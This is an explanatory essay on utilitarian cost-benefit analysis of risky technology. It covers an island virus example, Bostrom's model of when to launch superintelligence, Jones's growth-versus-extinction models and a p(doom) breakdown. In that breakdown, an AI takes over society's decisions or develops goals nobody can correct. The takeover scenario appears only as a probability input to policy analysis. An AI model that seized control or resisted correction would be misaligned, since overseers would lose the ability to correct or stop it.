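# Is a simple utilitarian cost-benefit analysis enough for decisions about advanced technology?

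## What is a simple utilitarian cost-benefit analysis of a technology?

A simple utilitarian cost-benefit analysis of a technology (here called the plain analysis) is a calculation of whether people as a whole would be better off with the technology or without it. An analyst lists the possible outcomes of each option (build the technology, delay it, ban it), adds up everyone's welfare in each outcome, weights each sum by the outcome's probability, and recommends the option with the highest total. The moral basis of the analysis is utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, counting everyone's welfare equally.

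Governments have long used a related method, risk-cost-benefit analysis. Shrader-Frechette (2005), in *A Defense of Risk-Cost-Benefit Analysis*, thought it very likely the most used economic method in the United States for judging technologies, from natural gas plants to the yellow dye in margarine. It is harder to apply to newer technologies. Fischhoff (2015), in *The realities of risk-cost-benefit analysis*, points out that people must often infer the effects of synthetic biology, nanotechnology or geoengineering long before anyone experiences them. That is a good reason to publish the calculations so that others can check them, and to be wary of the numbers that go into them.

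### Three assumptions

The plain analysis rests on three assumptions, and a person can accept some of them while rejecting others.

A simple utilitarian cost-benefit analysis assumes that welfare, meaning how well people's lives go for them, is all that matters in judging an outcome. A broken promise or a violated right counts only through its effects on people's welfare. The analysis also assumes that welfare adds up across people, so that a large enough gain to some can make up for a loss to others. In *Cost–Benefit Analysis*, Hansson (2010) distinguishes the claim that my gain can be compared with your loss and found larger from the claim that my gain cancels your loss. The first claim does not imply the second, and the simple analysis needs both.

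The remaining assumption concerns risk. The analyst multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and sums the results, which gives the option's expected value. A one-in-ten chance of losing 100 lives is then exactly as bad as the certain loss of ten. In symbols:

value of an option = Σ (probability of outcome × sum of everyone's welfare in that outcome)

An "outcome" in this formula is a greatly simplified description of the world's history that keeps the main features of ethical interest (Adler 2017, *A Better Calculus for Regulators*).

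Each of these assumptions is disputed. Prioritarians care about welfare but don't simply add it up, because they think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Sen (2000), in *The Discipline of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, accepts judging policies by their consequences but argues that violated rights and lost freedoms should count among those consequences, regardless of their effect on anyone's happiness. He also warns that using expected value requires a separate defence of both the probabilities and the demanding axioms behind the method.

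### A worked example

Suppose an island has 10 million inhabitants, each of whom can expect 40 more years of life. Biologists there have engineered a contagious virus that protects against heart disease. If it works, everyone gains one healthy year at the end of life, but if it mutates, it kills everyone immediately. We measure welfare in years of healthy life and let p be the probability of the mutation.

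Releasing the virus has an expected value of (1 − p) × 10 million − p × 400 million years of life, where p is the probability of catastrophe. Holding back has a value of zero, since nothing changes. The two are equal when p is 10/410, or about 2.4%, which is the break-even risk. If the true risk is 1%, release would gain an expected 5.9 million years of life. If it is 5%, release would lose an expected 10.5 million.

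The size of the population cancels out, so only the ratio of gain to loss matters. The break-even risk is always the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Charles Jones have built similar models of advanced AI, with numbers chosen much more carefully.

Many readers will find it hard to accept that a 2% chance of killing everyone on the island, in exchange for one more year of life each, passes the test.

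### The inputs that move the result

Four inputs do most of the work in calculations like this one, and reasonable people disagree about all of them.

The result of the analysis depends on whose welfare counts. On the person-affecting view, only benefits and harms to particular people count, which in a calculation like this means people alive now. On the impersonal view, the welfare of all possible future people counts too, including people whose existence depends on our choice. Suppose that 90 million more islanders would be born over the coming centuries, living 80 years each, if the present population survives. The mutation would then destroy 7.6 billion years of life instead of 400 million. If only the present islanders gain from the virus, the break-even risk falls from 2.4% to about 0.13%. If every later islander also gains a year, it is 1.3%. For humanity as a whole, the corresponding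 disaster is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of most of humanity's future value.

The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which later benefits count for less than present ones. Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the federal guidance for US regulators, set a default rate of 2%. If we apply this rate to the present islanders alone, their extra year counts as only 0.45 of a year because it arrives four decades from now, while the 40 years they stand to lose count as about 28. The break-even risk therefore drops to 1.6%. Discounting counts against release here because the danger is immediate and the benefit is late, even though it has a reputation for favouring those who want a technology's benefits soon. If the danger were far off, discounting would favour release.

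Diminishing marginal utility is the assumption that each further unit of income or life adds less welfare than the one before. Adler gives the example of $10,000, which adds less to a millionaire's welfare than to that of someone on an average income. If the islanders' forty-first year is worth half as much to them as an average year of the previous forty, the break-even risk is 1.2%.

No one has a record of past releases from which to count how often such a virus mutates, so analysts must estimate p from models and expert judgment. They can calculate the break-even risk without knowing p, so the experts only need to agree on whether p is above or below 2.4%. If half of them think it is 1% and half think it is 5%, the question remains unsettled.

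### Money in place of welfare

Governments' cost-benefit analysis looks similar and is often called utilitarian, but it adds up money rather than well-being. Shrader-Frechette describes three steps: identify all the risks, costs and benefits of an action, convert them into dollars, and add them up. The conversion generally relies on willingness to pay. Adler's version of the textbook method finds the change in each person's present income that would be worth exactly as much to her as the policy, then sums these amounts over the population.

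A cost-benefit analysis converts risks to life into money using the value of a statistical life. If people will pay $91 on average to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying this year, then 100,000 of them will together pay $9.1 million to prevent one expected death. That $9.1 million is the value of a statistical life. Hansson insists that it is what society tends to pay, or ought to pay, to save a life, not a price at which anyone may buy the right to kill someone.

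Adler used a simulated population to show how much the two methods can differ. He divided it into 25 equal groups by age and income, and assumed a regulation that cut everyone's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 and cost each person the same amount. He then calculated the most the regulation could cost per person and still be worthwhile. The limit was $91 under monetary cost-benefit analysis and $48 under a utilitarian sum in which each year's welfare equals the logarithm of income. At $70 per person, a government analyst would therefore approve the regulation, but a utilitarian would reject it.

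The gap comes from diminishing marginal utility. A $70 charge is the same cost in dollars whether a poor person or a rich one pays it, but the poor person loses far more welfare. The utilitarian limit also reflects the flat charge, and would have been higher if the rich had paid more of the bill. Prioritarian sums gave limits of $59 with moderate extra weight on the worse off and $78 with heavy weight, presumably because people who die young have had the least welfare over their lives and so get the most priority.

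Willingness to pay can also mislead about welfare for reasons unrelated to wealth. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, deny that satisfying people's preferences is the same as making them better off, since people sometimes want things for the sake of others and sometimes want what is bad for them because they have their facts wrong. Nyborg, in *Project Evaluation with Democratic Decision-Making*, concludes that the monetary method measures total net willingness to pay, "neither more nor less". Defenders of the method traditionally answer that the winners from an efficient project could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Sen finds this answer redundant if the winners do compensate the losers, because the final outcome already shows that everyone has gained, and unconvincing if they do not, because the losers have little reason to care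 that they could have been compensated.

Officials can correct for income by giving extra weight to dollars that go to poorer people. Britain's official appraisal manual, the Green Book, has recommended such weights, and the 2023 revision of the US government's Circular A-4 allowed them. The economist W. Kip Viscusi, who reviewed the draft, called them the circular's "most problematic component". The US government has since withdrawn the revision. A utilitarian would say that leaving the weights out is also an ethical choice, because it treats a dollar as worth the same to everybody.

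### The classic objections

The philosopher Mark Sagoff made the best-known attack on the monetary method in 1981, in *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima*. He had attended a meeting in Lewiston, New York, where parents living near buried radioactive waste from the Manhattan Project described their fear of leukaemia. An official told him afterwards that the parents were irrational because informed buyers in a free market would choose to live there.

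Sagoff thought the official had mistaken the kind of question the parents were raising. People act as consumers to get what they want for themselves, and as citizens to get what they think is right for the community, and these aims can conflict. Sagoff used himself as an example. He had fixed a couple of traffic tickets to save fifty dollars, then helped vote the corrupt judge out of office. An analyst who looks only at what people pay will record what he wanted as a consumer but miss what he thought was right as a citizen. Worse, the analyst treats moral judgments such as "this is wrong" as tastes with a price, but exempts the belief in efficiency, which is also a moral judgment, since no one asks economists what they would pay to have their theory adopted. Sagoff wanted legislators to settle such conflicts by debate and a vote.

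The complaint about money mostly does not apply to a simple utilitarian analysis, which counts how people's lives go and can ignore what they would pay. The complaint about citizens still applies, because a sum of welfare, like a sum of dollars, cannot include the parents' demand that someone justify the danger to them. Sagoff's charge that the analyst sees people only as locations where wants occur can be made about welfare too. But his argument is chiefly about who should decide. It leaves open whether the legislators, after debating, should choose the option with the most welfare, and he did not object to calculating the cheapest way to reach a goal once they had chosen it. James Lenman similarly argues that cost-benefit findings may sometimes inform political deliberation but cannot replace it.

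A different objection is that some things should never be traded for benefits. Shrader-Frechette cites the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who held that people have a right not to be caused to contract cancer, and that no benefit to others can justify violating it. This kind of rule is a moral constraint, which forbids some acts even when they would do more good. Critics sometimes express the objection by saying that a human life has infinite value, but Oxford University Press' *Cost-benefit analysis* notes that this makes it hard to explain why saving two lives is better than saving one.

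Hansson observes that analysts tend to omit effects they cannot quantify, such as social isolation or cultural loss, which biases the comparison towards options with drawbacks of that kind. A simple utilitarian cost-benefit analysis has the same weakness.

### Shrader-Frechette's defence

Shrader-Frechette accepts much of the criticism of cost-benefit analysis but denies that it counts against the method. She argues that rejecting a procedure requires having a better one, and that critics who appeal to wisdom or intuition rarely say whose intuitions should prevail when people disagree. She knows of no economist who wanted the analysis to be the sole basis for a decision.

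Her main claim is that the method is a formal calculus, which people have mostly used with utilitarian values but could use with others. Analysts can exclude options that violate rights before they weigh costs and benefits. They can give extra weight to the worst-off, as the philosopher John Rawls might, or to risks that fall unequally. Someone who believes that future generations have rights equal to our own can set the discount rate at zero. For inviolable rights, she cites the decision analyst Ralph Keeney's suggestion to score any violation at minus infinity. Because the choice of weights is contentious, she would have groups with opposed ethical views each carry out their own analysis. She reports that Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, had done this successfully.

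This is a persuasive defence of calculating, but assigning minus infinity to the violation of a right works badly. Minus infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still minus infinity, so the islanders would have to refuse the virus even at a risk of one in a trillion. If holding back also carried a slight chance of violating a right, both options would score minus infinity and the calculation could not rank them. Letting analysts choose any weights they like also means that the method no longer favours any particular answer, and the argument moves to the weights. Shrader-Frechette is therefore defending something broader than the plain analysis, which fixes the weights in advance by counting one unit of welfare the same whoever receives it and however it comes about.

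### Three qualifications and a test

Three kinds of reason might justify departing from those fixed weights or from the verdict they lead to. Moral considerations other than total welfare may matter, such as constraints, priority for the worse off, and moral uncertainty (uncertainty about which moral view is correct). Institutions may need to be especially cautious, either to preserve option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, or to follow the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protection against serious harm before it is proven. And there may be a presumption in favour of progress, the default belief that new technology is beneficial unless there is specific evidence against it.

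We can test each consideration by its effect on the result, which can take four forms. First, it may reverse the verdict. If the islanders have an absolute right not to be endangered without their consent, nobody may release the virus over their objections, however small the risk. Second, it may change the break-even risk. If deaths that someone imposes count twice as heavily as other losses of life, the break-even risk falls from 2.4% to 1.2%, which changes the decision if the estimated risk is 2% but not if it is 1%. Third, it may change who decides and how. If the islanders are entitled to a vote, the biologists' calculation becomes one piece of evidence for them to consider. Fourth, it may change nothing. If everyone on the island earns the same, giving extra weight to people on low incomes leaves the break-even risk at 2.4%.

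## What does the analysis say about advanced AI if only people alive today count?

The islanders with the engineered virus each stood to gain one year of life or lose forty, so their break-even risk was 2.4%. Superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field, might lead to a cure for ageing. People alive today could then live for centuries, so the break-even risk would be much higher. Bostrom (2026) calculates it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He takes the person-affecting view throughout, leaves the impersonal view for later work, and says that his results do not on their own support any particular policy.

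### Launch now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that without superintelligence, people alive today would live another 40 years on average, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. Superintelligence could lead to medicine that keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that constant risk, people would live about another 1,400 years on average.

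Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. This is the island rule again, with a gain of 1,360 years and a loss of 40.

Even a much smaller benefit gives a high break-even risk. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 more years instead of 40, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the break-even risk would be about 67%.

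The figures are high because everyone in the model is going to die anyway. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for a heart patient who expects to live only a few more months, and who may sensibly choose the surgery even though it could kill her. He prefers this to critics' comparison with Russian roulette, where a person who refuses to play is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and giving up superintelligence would not save them.

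But the break-even risk is only the highest risk worth taking if the alternative is never developing advanced AI. Waiting until it is safer may be better than developing it now or never, just as a patient may do better to wait for a better surgeon.

### How long to wait

Suppose that safety research steadily reduces the risk. Each year of delay then makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. Bostrom's timing model uses these quantities:

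- t is the number of years until launch, and t* is the best value of t.
- m0 is the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40 or 0.025.
- m1 is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.0007.
- p0 is the probability of catastrophe if the launch happens today.
- r is the rate at which that probability falls. If it falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g), so a fall of 10% a year gives r = 0.105.

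A person's expected remaining years of life, if the launch happens at time t, are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−r·t)) × 1/m1

The first term is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The second is her chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative of E(t) to zero gives

p0·e^(−r·t) = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

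and solving for t gives the best delay:

t* = (1/r) ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

If the risk falls by 10% a year, t* is about 8 months when the risk starts at 20% and about 9.4 years when it starts at 50%. The higher starting risk lengthens the wait, but the risk at launch is about 19% in both cases because p0 does not appear on the right-hand side of the condition above.

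At that point, one more year of safety work would remove about 2 percentage points of risk. But each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during the year and missing a launch that has an 81% chance of success, which lowers their chance of benefiting by about 2 points. After that, waiting lowers their chance of benefiting more than the extra safety work raises it.

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch, because slow progress makes waiting nearly useless and fast progress soon removes most of the risk. For a starting risk of 50%, the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give no delay if the risk falls by 1% a year, 9.4 years if it falls by 10%, 3.9 years if it falls by 50%, and 1.7 years if it falls by 90%. Long delays require a very high starting risk that falls slowly. For a risk of 95% falling by 1% a year, the formula gives a delay of 31 years, although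 the table shows 14.3.

Departing from the best delay changes the expected years of life surprisingly little. With a starting risk of 20%, waiting the recommended 8 months adds less than one year to an expected 1,120. Waiting ten years instead would lower the expectation by about 9% and reduce the risk at launch from 19% to 7%. About a fifth of the people now alive would die of ordinary causes in those ten years, but anyone with a reason outside the model to want a lower risk could get this large reduction by accepting the 9% loss.

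### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

The 97% figure assumes that a year of life centuries from now counts as much as next year. At a discount rate of 3%, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. So if the choice is to launch now or never, the break-even risk falls to 44%. The best delays also get longer, because discounting shrinks the distant benefit but not the danger of dying at launch.

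Life after superintelligence might also be better than life now. If it were twice as good, the break-even risk would climb back to 72% and the delays would shorten. But with the risk falling by 10% a year and a 3% discount rate, even an infinitely good future would justify immediate launch only if the risk were below 34%. If only that future matters, the aim is to maximise the chance of reaching it, which can require waiting. A large enough gap in quality also reverses the effect of discounting, because an impatient person then wants the better life to start soon.

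The last adjustment is for diminishing marginal utility in years of life. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He makes the value of a life proportional to its (discounted, quality-adjusted) length raised to the power 0.74, a typical figure from health economics studies. Doubling the length of a life then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable.

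The table below adds the adjustments one at a time. The delays are based on the assumption that the risk falls by 10% a year, and the break-even figures after the first row follow from Bostrom's formulas.

| Assumptions | Break-even risk, now or never | Best delay from 20% risk | Best delay from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Plus 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
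| Plus life twice as good after launch | 72% | none | 6.7 years |
| Plus diminishing marginal utility | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The adjustments partly cancel out. None of them brings the tolerable risk anywhere near the islanders' 2.4%.

### Why move fast and pause late?

In the analysis so far, safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks it would improve fastest just after artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks) becomes available, because researchers could then study the actual system and use it to help with their research. After a few months or years, they would have solved the easier problems and progress would slow.

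In one scenario of his multiphase model, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that. If the starting risk is 20%, the best pause between having AGI and deploying it is 9 months. If it is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which is when the 25%-a-year phase ends.

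The first 1.3 years of a pause cut the risk by 48%. At the rate of progress before AGI, the same reduction would take almost 13 years. So if a decision-maker in this scenario could also speed up the development of AGI, the best plan at either starting risk would be to develop it immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and deploy it 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have arrived. Bostrom's motto for the general strategy of developing AGI quickly and then pausing before deployment is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the starting risk were 80%, speeding up development would no longer be worthwhile.

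This advice depends on the assumed rates, which are illustrative. Researchers plausibly learn more from a real system than from its predecessors. But if the system hid its faults well, progress in the early months could be much slower than 70% a year, and the reason for hurrying towards AGI would weaken. The pause also has to be possible. Bostrom observes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, a shorter lead than the 1.3-year pause would need, and he lists many ways a badly executed pause could backfire. In another version of the model, developers use the results of safety tests to decide how long to delay.

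### Growth against extinction

Bostrom's high figures come mainly from longer life. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, started with income growth, the benefit economists usually study. In his first model, running an advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but carries a small yearly risk of extinction, and Jones asked how long people should run it.

They should continue for as long as

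δ × v(c) < g

where δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth rate, c is consumption per person, and v(c) is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. An American's year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v(c) is about 6. If δ is 1%, the yearly cost is 6% of consumption and the gain is 10%, so it makes sense to start. As people grow richer a year of life becomes worth more to them, and they should stop when v(c) reaches 10.

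How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses a standard utility function with a curvature parameter γ:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

A higher γ means utility flattens sooner. When γ = 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, which raises their consumption 55-fold and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%. If δ is 2% instead of 1%, the loss is 12% against a gain of 10%, so they should not start at all.

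For any γ above 1, utility cannot exceed ū, so even infinite consumption is worth only a limited amount. This matters in Jones's second model, where adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. Jones compares adoption with a world in which consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
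|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, greater wealth alone justifies very little extinction risk. Halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, raises the highest acceptable risk to between a quarter and a third. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", so a person trades one chance of dying against another and diminishing returns to consumption do not apply.

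Bostrom's formula leads to the same conclusion. If the death rate falls from 1% to 0.5% and the discount rate is 1%, longer life alone gives a break-even risk of 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%. That accounts for nearly all of the 26.5% that Jones finds when γ is 3. Jones's calculation also counts people born later, but the birth rate affects it only by lowering the effective discount rate, so the same figures apply to people alive today who discount at 1%.

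If AI mainly makes people richer and γ is 2 or more, a 10% risk is far too high, even for those who ignore future generations. If AI also makes people live much longer, a 10% risk can be acceptable. Jones thinks values of γ above 1 are more sensible, partly because lower values imply that society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption.

### How much is a safer launch worth?

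People who would accept a large risk still have good reason to reduce it. In Bostrom's simplest model, removing one percentage point of risk adds 14 years to the life expectancy of each person alive. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should spend to make it safer.

Jones compares the risk from AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in lost economic activity when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

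US agencies put the value of a statistical life at around $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head ($85,000). But money can remove only some of the risk, so Jones multiplies three cautious numbers:

safety spending ÷ consumption = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

Here 0.01 is the effectiveness of spending (spending 1% more cuts the risk by 0.01%), 1% is the risk, and 180 is the value of a life in years of average consumption. The calculation excludes the value of future generations.

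Jones's full model gives larger answers. It assumes a 1% risk at the end of ten years, and that spending could remove at most half of that risk. It also assumes that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was very low or the money did too little good. In the baseline case, it also falls to zero if either the risk is a tenth as large or spending is a fifth as effective.

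Jones concedes that the comparison with Covid is imperfect, since the pandemic was short and few people would say that 4% was the right amount. The bigger weakness is that he has to assume how effective the spending would be, because no one has measured it. Eight per cent of American GDP is over $2 trillion a year, and safety research probably couldn't use that much money well. The case for 1% is much stronger, because it holds under most of the changes he makes to the inputs.

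### Life extension without superintelligence

For his main results, Bostrom compares a world in which superintelligence cures ageing with one in which nothing does. If ordinary medicine might also cure it, people have less to lose by waiting for superintelligence.

This makes only a moderate difference to the choice between launching now and never launching. If s is the chance that people alive today would get their 1,400 years anyway, the break-even risk is (1 − s) × 97%. That is 73% if s is a quarter and 49% if s is a half. It would fall to 10% only if a medical breakthrough were nearly certain.

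The best delay is much more sensitive. If people lived longer, they would be more likely to survive a wait for the risk to fall. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, with no discounting. If ordinary medicine doubled remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the best delay would rise from 8 months to 6.6 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 10%. If medicine cut the death rate by 90%, the best delay would be 24 years and the risk at launch would be under 2%.

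Bostrom accepts that it might make sense to launch AGI in 50 years' time, when it would be much safer, if we expected a treatment to slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. Most of us could then expect to live to see AGI. But he doubts that such a treatment will come quickly. New medicines need long trials and then more time to reach most of the world, and he thinks such breakthroughs are more plausible if AGI is still several decades away. If the death rate changes sharply around the time AGI arrives, he expects it to rise, because systems slightly weaker than AGI could help people make bioweapons or set off a major war. A higher death rate would favour a shorter pause.

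He also reruns the multiphase model with the death rate dropping to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI becomes available. The best pauses get longer, "but not dramatically so". They don't grow more because most of the safety gains come early in the pause, and because the 3% discount rate gives later benefits less weight even when people are in little danger of dying.

The second reason will satisfy only readers who accept the discount rate. In the simpler timing model, if the death rate is cut by 90%, the best delay is 24 years when all years of life count equally and are equally good. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after launch, the best delay drops to 4.5 years. Bostrom himself finds longer waits when he lowers the rate to 1.5%.

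His reply also omits any estimate of how likely medicine is to greatly extend life without superintelligence, though he models the speed of safety progress in great detail. His main tables in effect set that probability at zero. He allows that weaker AI might produce such medicine, in which case developers could delay superintelligence without delaying the medicine. For people in their twenties and thirties, who can wait longest, the probability could easily determine whether the best delay is months or decades.

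### Would people accept the gamble?

In the model, death is the worst outcome of a failed launch, but some failures could be worse, such as permanent subjection to a hostile system or to the people who control it. If a failed launch were as bad for people as 1,400 good years are good, the 97% would fall to 49%.

The model also adds up years of life without regard to who gets them. Bostrom notes that the probability of catastrophe can also represent the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch certain to kill nine people in ten would then pass the simplest test, since the average person could expect 140 years instead of 40. Anyone who agrees with Hansson that one person's gain does not cancel another's loss will reject that conclusion. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, but he admits that many people think extinction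 is worse.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that most people do not want what the model maximises. He thinks an average person would balk at even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. He also criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent.

Bostrom can answer that people misjudge their own interests, and that the plain analysis counts welfare rather than preferences. But he took the exponent of 0.74 from studies of people's preferences about length of life, so he cannot easily set their preferences aside when they refuse the gamble. The exponent also implies that, before discounting, a person with 40 years left should accept a coin toss between immediate death and 102 more years. Many people would surely refuse. If someone would insist on 160 years, their exponent is 0.5, and the break-even risk in the last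 row of the first table falls from 61% to 47%.

Even 47% is far above 1%. Diminishing returns alone would bring the figure down to 1% only if people placed almost no value on extra years of life. A study Bostrom cites suggests that they do value them. More than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. If Haggstrom is right about the average person, the refusal probably comes from something the model leaves out, such as concern for people not yet born or anger that someone else is choosing to take the risk.

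## How does the answer change if future people count?

When Bostrom counted only people alive today, waiting for a safer launch did a lot of harm, because some of them would die before it happened. On the impersonal view, those deaths still matter, but so does everyone who might live later, and there could be an enormous number of them. Bostrom had already worked out what this implies in a 2003 argument about what he called astronomical waste.

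### Astronomical waste

Our galaxy belongs to the Virgo Supercluster, which has roughly 10 trillion (10¹³) stars. If people eventually settled all of it, with 10 billion people around each star, 10²³ people would be alive at a time. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so if each person lives for a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster prevents about 30 trillion lives. The loss is greater if computers can run human minds. A star's energy could power 10⁴² operations a second and a brain needs about 10¹⁷, which allows 10²⁵ minds per star. Each second of delay then prevents around 10²⁹ lives, by Bostrom's rounding.

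Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian should not develop technology as fast as possible, because extinction would lose the entire future, while delay would lose only a small part of it. Considering only the losses from delay would lead to the opposite conclusion.

Suppose the future lasts T years and is worth V per year, and let S be the probability that humanity survives to have it. After a delay of d years, its expected value is

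S × V × (T − d)

The delay costs S × V × d. Raising S by one percentage point gains about 0.01 × V × T. The two are equal when

d = 0.01 × T / S

Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is one billion and S is close to 1, then d is about 10 million years, and a longer future or a lower S makes d larger. So reducing existential risk by one percentage point can be worth a delay of over 10 million years. The number of stars cancels out, just as the size of the island's population did.

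By the same formula, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by more than one in a billion. In Bostrom's 2026 model, the delay had to lower the risk by about 2 percentage points.

The argument supports delaying advanced AI but not abandoning it. If humanity needs advanced AI to settle other stars, never building it would also be an existential catastrophe, since most of the future's value would be lost. The argument also depends on delay lowering the total risk, which people who expect other dangers to grow in the meantime dispute.

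### What discounting does

The figure of 10 million years depends on counting welfare a billion years from now as much as welfare today. At a discount rate of 2% a year, an endless future of constant yearly value is worth only 50 times its first year. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is then worth a delay of six months.

If survival is likely, the acceptable delay is roughly 0.01 divided by the rate at which the benefits of a launch shrink while people wait. The table applies this formula to several views, assuming the future has the same value every year once it begins.

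| Whose welfare counts, and how | Delay worth accepting for one percentage point less risk |
|---|---|
| People alive today, no discounting | 5 months |
| Everyone, discounted at 2% a year | 6 months |
| Everyone, discounted at 0.2% a year | 5 years |
| Everyone, no discounting, but a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of extinction from other causes | 100 years |
| Everyone, no discounting, for a billion years | 10 million years |

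The first two rows nearly agree because the yearly death rate of 2.5% has the same effect as a discount rate. So an analyst who includes all future generations but discounts them at 2% will recommend almost the same delay as one who ignores them.

Discounting welfare itself is hard to defend on utilitarian grounds. At 2% a year, one life today counts as much as about 20,000 lives in 500 years, which is not what most people mean by counting everyone equally. But even if everyone's welfare counts equally, a constant yearly chance of extinction from other causes has the same effect as a discount rate, as Growiec and Prettner (2026) point out in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They think that natural risks alone would give humanity at least a few hundred thousand more years, and that nuclear and biological weapons may shorten this by a factor of ten to a hundred. On those figures, one percentage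 point of extinction risk is worth decades or centuries of delay. A figure of 10 million years assumes that the danger later almost disappears, perhaps because people live around so many stars that no single disaster could kill them all.

### How much risk would a planner accept?

Growiec and Prettner, who are economists, study a different choice, between taking a gamble on advanced AI and never taking it. Their AI can do every economically valuable task better than people, and it takes over society's main decisions, for good or ill. They divide the route to disaster into four steps: the AI arrives (p₁), it takes over (p₂), its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃), or its goals are good at first but nobody can correct them when they later go wrong (p₄). The probability of doom, meaning extinction or permanent disempowerment, is

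p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If every step has a probability of 50%, p(doom) is 19%. The economists think nobody can estimate these numbers well, so they instead calculate the highest risk that a benevolent social planner would accept.

Without a takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year for ever. With a successful one, it grows by 30% in their main case. The planner adds up discounted utility over all future time, using the same kind of utility function as Jones, with θ in place of his γ. The main case has θ = 1.5, which puts a ceiling on utility, and a discount rate of 3%. Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would go ahead only under these conditions:

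- If the AI is certain to cause extinction eventually, this must be at least 196 years away.
- If the only danger is immediate extinction, its probability must be below 0.28%.
- If the immediate risk is 0.003%, and goals that nobody can correct would kill everyone after 50 years, the probability of such goals must be below 1.2%.
- If the yearly risk keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner never goes ahead.

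The next table shows what happens at other discount rates, still with 30% growth.

| Discount rate | 0.2% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest immediate risk, θ = 1 | 88% | 69% | 45% | 34% |
| Highest immediate risk, θ = 1.5 | 0.08% | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction, θ = 1.5 | 3,567 years | 613 years | 196 years | 118 years |

A more patient planner accepts more immediate risk when θ is 1 and less when θ is 1.5. When θ is 1, utility has no ceiling, so the gap in utility between faster and slower growth keeps widening, and a patient planner puts a high value on those later gains. When θ is 1.5, even slow growth eventually brings people close to a ceiling. AI then only gets them there sooner, and a patient planner won't risk extinction to save time. Bostrom's 2003 argument follows the same reasoning, but with a limit on how long galaxies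 last instead of a limit on how good life can get.

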